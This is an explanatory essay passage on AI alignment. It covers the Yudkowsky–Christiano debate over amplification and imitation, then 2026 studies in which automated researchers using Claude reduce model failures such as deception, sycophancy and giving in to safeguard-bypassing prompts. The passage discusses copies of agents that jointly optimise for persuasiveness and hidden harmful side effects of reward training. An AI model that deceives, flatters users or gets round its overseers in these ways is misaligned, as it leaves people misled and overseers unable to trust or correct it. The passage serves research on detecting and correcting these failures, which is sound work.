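Yudkowsky's central objection is that a system can be misaligned, or work against what people want, even if all its parts are aligned. He compares such a system to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules that let the room as a whole converse in Chinese. If the room orders a meal, the person inside can't influence the choice because they don't know what the symbols mean. Yudkowsky thought that if well-meaning people each spent a day on a small piece of a problem and none of them understood the whole, their good intentions couldn't guide the result either.

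Yudkowsky asked how such a group could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that he thought no everyday metaphor could explain, if each member starts the day knowing arithmetic, understands algebra by evening and then leaves. He could see how the members might carry out the steps of some intelligent program without understanding it, but then the program would be inventing the method, and the members' values would not constrain it.

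According to MIRI's text, Christiano answered that misalignment results from specific pressures, such as a search for whatever scores best by some measure. He didn't claim that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. He wanted to build weak agents that don't run harmful searches, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding such a search, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, which would leave designers with the original problem. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and he hoped to settle it by testing simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

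This answers the objection as Yudkowsky stated it, but someone still has to be able to tell a harmless combination of agents from a harmful one, which is difficult. Suppose a thousand copies of Hugh each improve one sentence of a report on the bridge, and each keeps the wording that the next copy finds more convincing. Even if every copy is honest, together they are searching for the most persuasive report. The 2018 experiment couldn't test for this because its scripts left no room for persuasion.

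Yudkowsky was more hopeful about perfect imitation, which he considered the most interesting part of the idea. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person is exactly as trustworthy as the person. Training for results gives no such assurance. If engineers reward a program for solving Rubik's Cubes, they can check that it solves them, but not whether it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit phone signals.

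But he thought that imitating someone perfectly is harder than outperforming them. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI able to imitate people perfectly might therefore be dangerous before anyone could use it for amplification. A less exact imitation might pass as human, but passing would rule out only the faults that humans can detect.

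Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, but said he was relying instead on solutions to two other problems: giving the overseer enough insight into the agent to notice harmful side effects, and finding the rare situations in which the agent would behave terribly. He said that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

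Since 2018, language models have made imitating people look much easier, but this progress is not evidence that an imitation stays trustworthy when a million copies of it each work on a fragment of a problem. Amplification also still depends on solving the problem of hidden knowledge, which is the first of Christiano's two problems and was the main difficulty of the 2014 loop.

### Models that help correct other models

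In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described frontier AI models as already helping to develop their successors, and considered whether they could also help align those successors. The critics that OpenAI trained to find bugs are fairly close to the 2014 loop, since a person still judges the work with a model's help. In more recent projects, models do much of the research on how to train other models.

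One of these projects studies how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic built AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and use the results to decide what to try next, and found that the agents outperformed human researchers. This is closer to Christiano's other suggestion, that Arthur could advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, than to Hugh consulting Arthur about a rating, because the agents work on the method of supervision and leave the individual judgments to the weaker model.

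*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that corrects safety failures in language models through further training, with minimal human intervention. The agent reduced the rate of failures such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and did better than methods that don't adapt to their results. It is meant to leave people with much less to do than Christiano's random reviews, which also save human time but still rely on a person's judgment to determine what counts as good.

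The most extensive test is in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Automated researchers using Anthropic's model Claude tried to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. They proposed training methods and data, tested the results on several safety benchmarks at once, and tried to preserve the trained model's general abilities. The best methods reduced all ten kinds of failure, and also worked on a held-out benchmark, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had worked with.

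For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If the original model scored 60%, for example, these improvements would raise it to 94% and 68%. Anthropic credits the larger gain to iterative testing, so the difference may reflect how many ideas a machine can try as much as how good its ideas are. Starting the automated researchers off with human ideas didn't improve their results.

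The method works on larger models, which is encouraging for bootstrapping because each overseer in a chain has to guide a more capable system than any it has dealt with before. But size is only a rough measure of ability, and the larger models weren't trying to defeat the correction.

The main difference from the 2014 loop is that the score comes from a benchmark. Claude could try a method, check its score and try again, without a person having to decide whether each answer was honest. Bootstrapping is meant for tasks where no such benchmark exists and the assisted overseer's judgment is the only score available. The version of the study titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* limits its claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. If Arthur failed to mention the road sign, a benchmark would reveal it only if someone had already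 thought to test for that kind of omission.

The models Claude corrects don't advise the people who judge Claude, so its work also isn't circular in the way Arthur's is. This avoids the danger that an agent will corrupt its own overseer, but it means a better-behaved model doesn't produce a better overseer for the next round.
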